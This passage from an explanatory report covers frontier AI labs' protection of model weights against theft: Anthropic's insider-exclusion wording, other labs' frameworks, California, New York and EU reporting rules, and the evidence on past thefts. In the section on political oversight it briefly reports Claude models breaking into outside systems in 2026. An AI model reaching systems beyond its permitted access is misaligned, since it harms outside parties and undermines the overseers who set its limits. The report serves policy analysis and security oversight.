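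Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The policy listed "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees" as separate groups, and an ordinary reader would not expect a Google executive to count as an Anthropic insider. Karnofsky's argument is stronger on the size of the risk. Habryka himself estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

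Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's record of changes. The version that replaced it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic activated the standard for the first time later that month. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older policy tied specific security measures to specific capability levels. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, argues that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions.

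The August 2026 report still covers corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders, so it matters whether a cloud provider's staff count as corporate spies or as insiders. The argument over how to classify them was about executives who would steal on purpose, but an attacker could also deceive a provider's technician. A lab that treats such technicians as insiders should say whether it also excludes outsiders who take over their accounts.

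### What other labs publish

Other labs' published policies give less detail about weight security than Anthropic's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for layered defences, restricted access and independent security audits. In 2024, OpenAI also described how it protects its research systems, including by requiring more than one person to approve sensitive access. Its accounts of the malicious packages that reached its machines in 2026 are more informative than either document, because they show where a planned control was missing.

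Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities. This makes these targets easier to compare with RAND's published measures, but doesn't show that Google has reached the recommended levels. Google's old figure on account takeovers is still one of the few published measurements of how well a security control protects employees at a company that trains frontier models.

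In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect a high-risk model from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion. Theft is not a concern for the many models whose weights Meta has released. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI claims to have security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker, but it gives almost no detail that would let a reader test the claim.

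None of these policies gives the number of people who can reach the weights, the number of laptops exempt from the usual rules or the results of a penetration test. Anthropic doesn't publish this information either. A reader comparing labs should record the missing details as unknown rather than as evidence of good or bad security. Even a secure lab has reason to withhold some of them, because an attacker could use them.

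### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with its AI Act.

| Rules | Weight security | Reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
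| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a similar framework | Within 72 hours for incidents the law covers |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop and adopt suitable measures, including some against social engineering | Within five days for a serious breach, including theft of weights |

The condition in California's law leaves a large gap. If a spy copied a model and nobody was hurt, that part of the law would not require the lab to report the theft. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have covered a theft that clearly raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Later amendments replaced much of that bill with text based on California's law.

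Even when a lab reports an incident, the public may not hear about it. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Labs that follow the EU code report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Both California and the EU code let labs remove sensitive details from what they publish.

None of these rules requires inspections of every lab. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including false statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risks, but the law does not require regular audits. New York is setting up an oversight office in its financial regulator. The European Commission has the strongest powers, since it can demand information, evaluate models and, from August 2026, fine companies. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and xAI signed only the chapter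 on safety and security, but both companies must still meet the AI Act's requirements on cybersecurity and serious incidents for their most capable models.

The new laws have already produced more documents. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the company's older safety policy. An enforcer can compare a lab's conduct with its published framework, but someone still has to find out what the lab did.

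Politicians can also question a lab, but a single member of Congress cannot force it to answer. After Claude models broke into outside systems in 2026, US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Some of the answers might help an attacker, but Anthropic could give them confidentially to a regulator or an independent reviewer.

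### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model this way

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights by deceiving an employee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights by any method up to December 2025. The companies involved in the main public incidents since then reported no loss of weights. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, but public accounts do not describe anyone tricking an employee.

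The absence of a known case is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a criminal gang has stolen a frontier model. A gang would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, so suppose a theft would have a 90 per cent chance of becoming public. If no case has appeared, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

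An intelligence service that steals weights has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. If a theft by a state had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the same starting estimate of 20 per cent would fall only to about 18 per cent if no theft were reported. These probabilities are illustrative, but the difference between the two results does not depend on their exact values. The public record is therefore fairly reassuring about criminals who attract attention, but it is very weak evidence about a patient state.

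A lack of known thefts through social engineering doesn't show that it is an unlikely way in. A lab that discovers a theft may never find out how it began, particularly if the attacker deleted the malware from an engineer's laptop. If no theft has succeeded, engineers may have resisted deception, later security controls may have stopped the attackers, or attackers may have wanted something easier to steal.

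### Questions to put to a lab

A lab may have good reason not to publish its answers to some of these questions, but it should be able to give them to an independent reviewer.

- Which attackers do you not plan to stop, and does that group include your cloud providers' staff or someone who has taken over their accounts?
- How many people and automated accounts can reach the weights today, and how many could a year ago?
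- What share of research engineers have exemptions from your rules on laptops and software?
- When did outside testers last start from an engineer's compromised laptop, how far did they get, and who outside the company has read the full results?
- How many of last year's incidents did your own monitoring find, and how long had each been going on?
- Can anyone change important training code or an evaluation result without a second person's approval?
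- Which contractors can use unreleased models, and who checks the people they hire?
- If someone stole a model and nobody was hurt, whom would you tell, and how soon?
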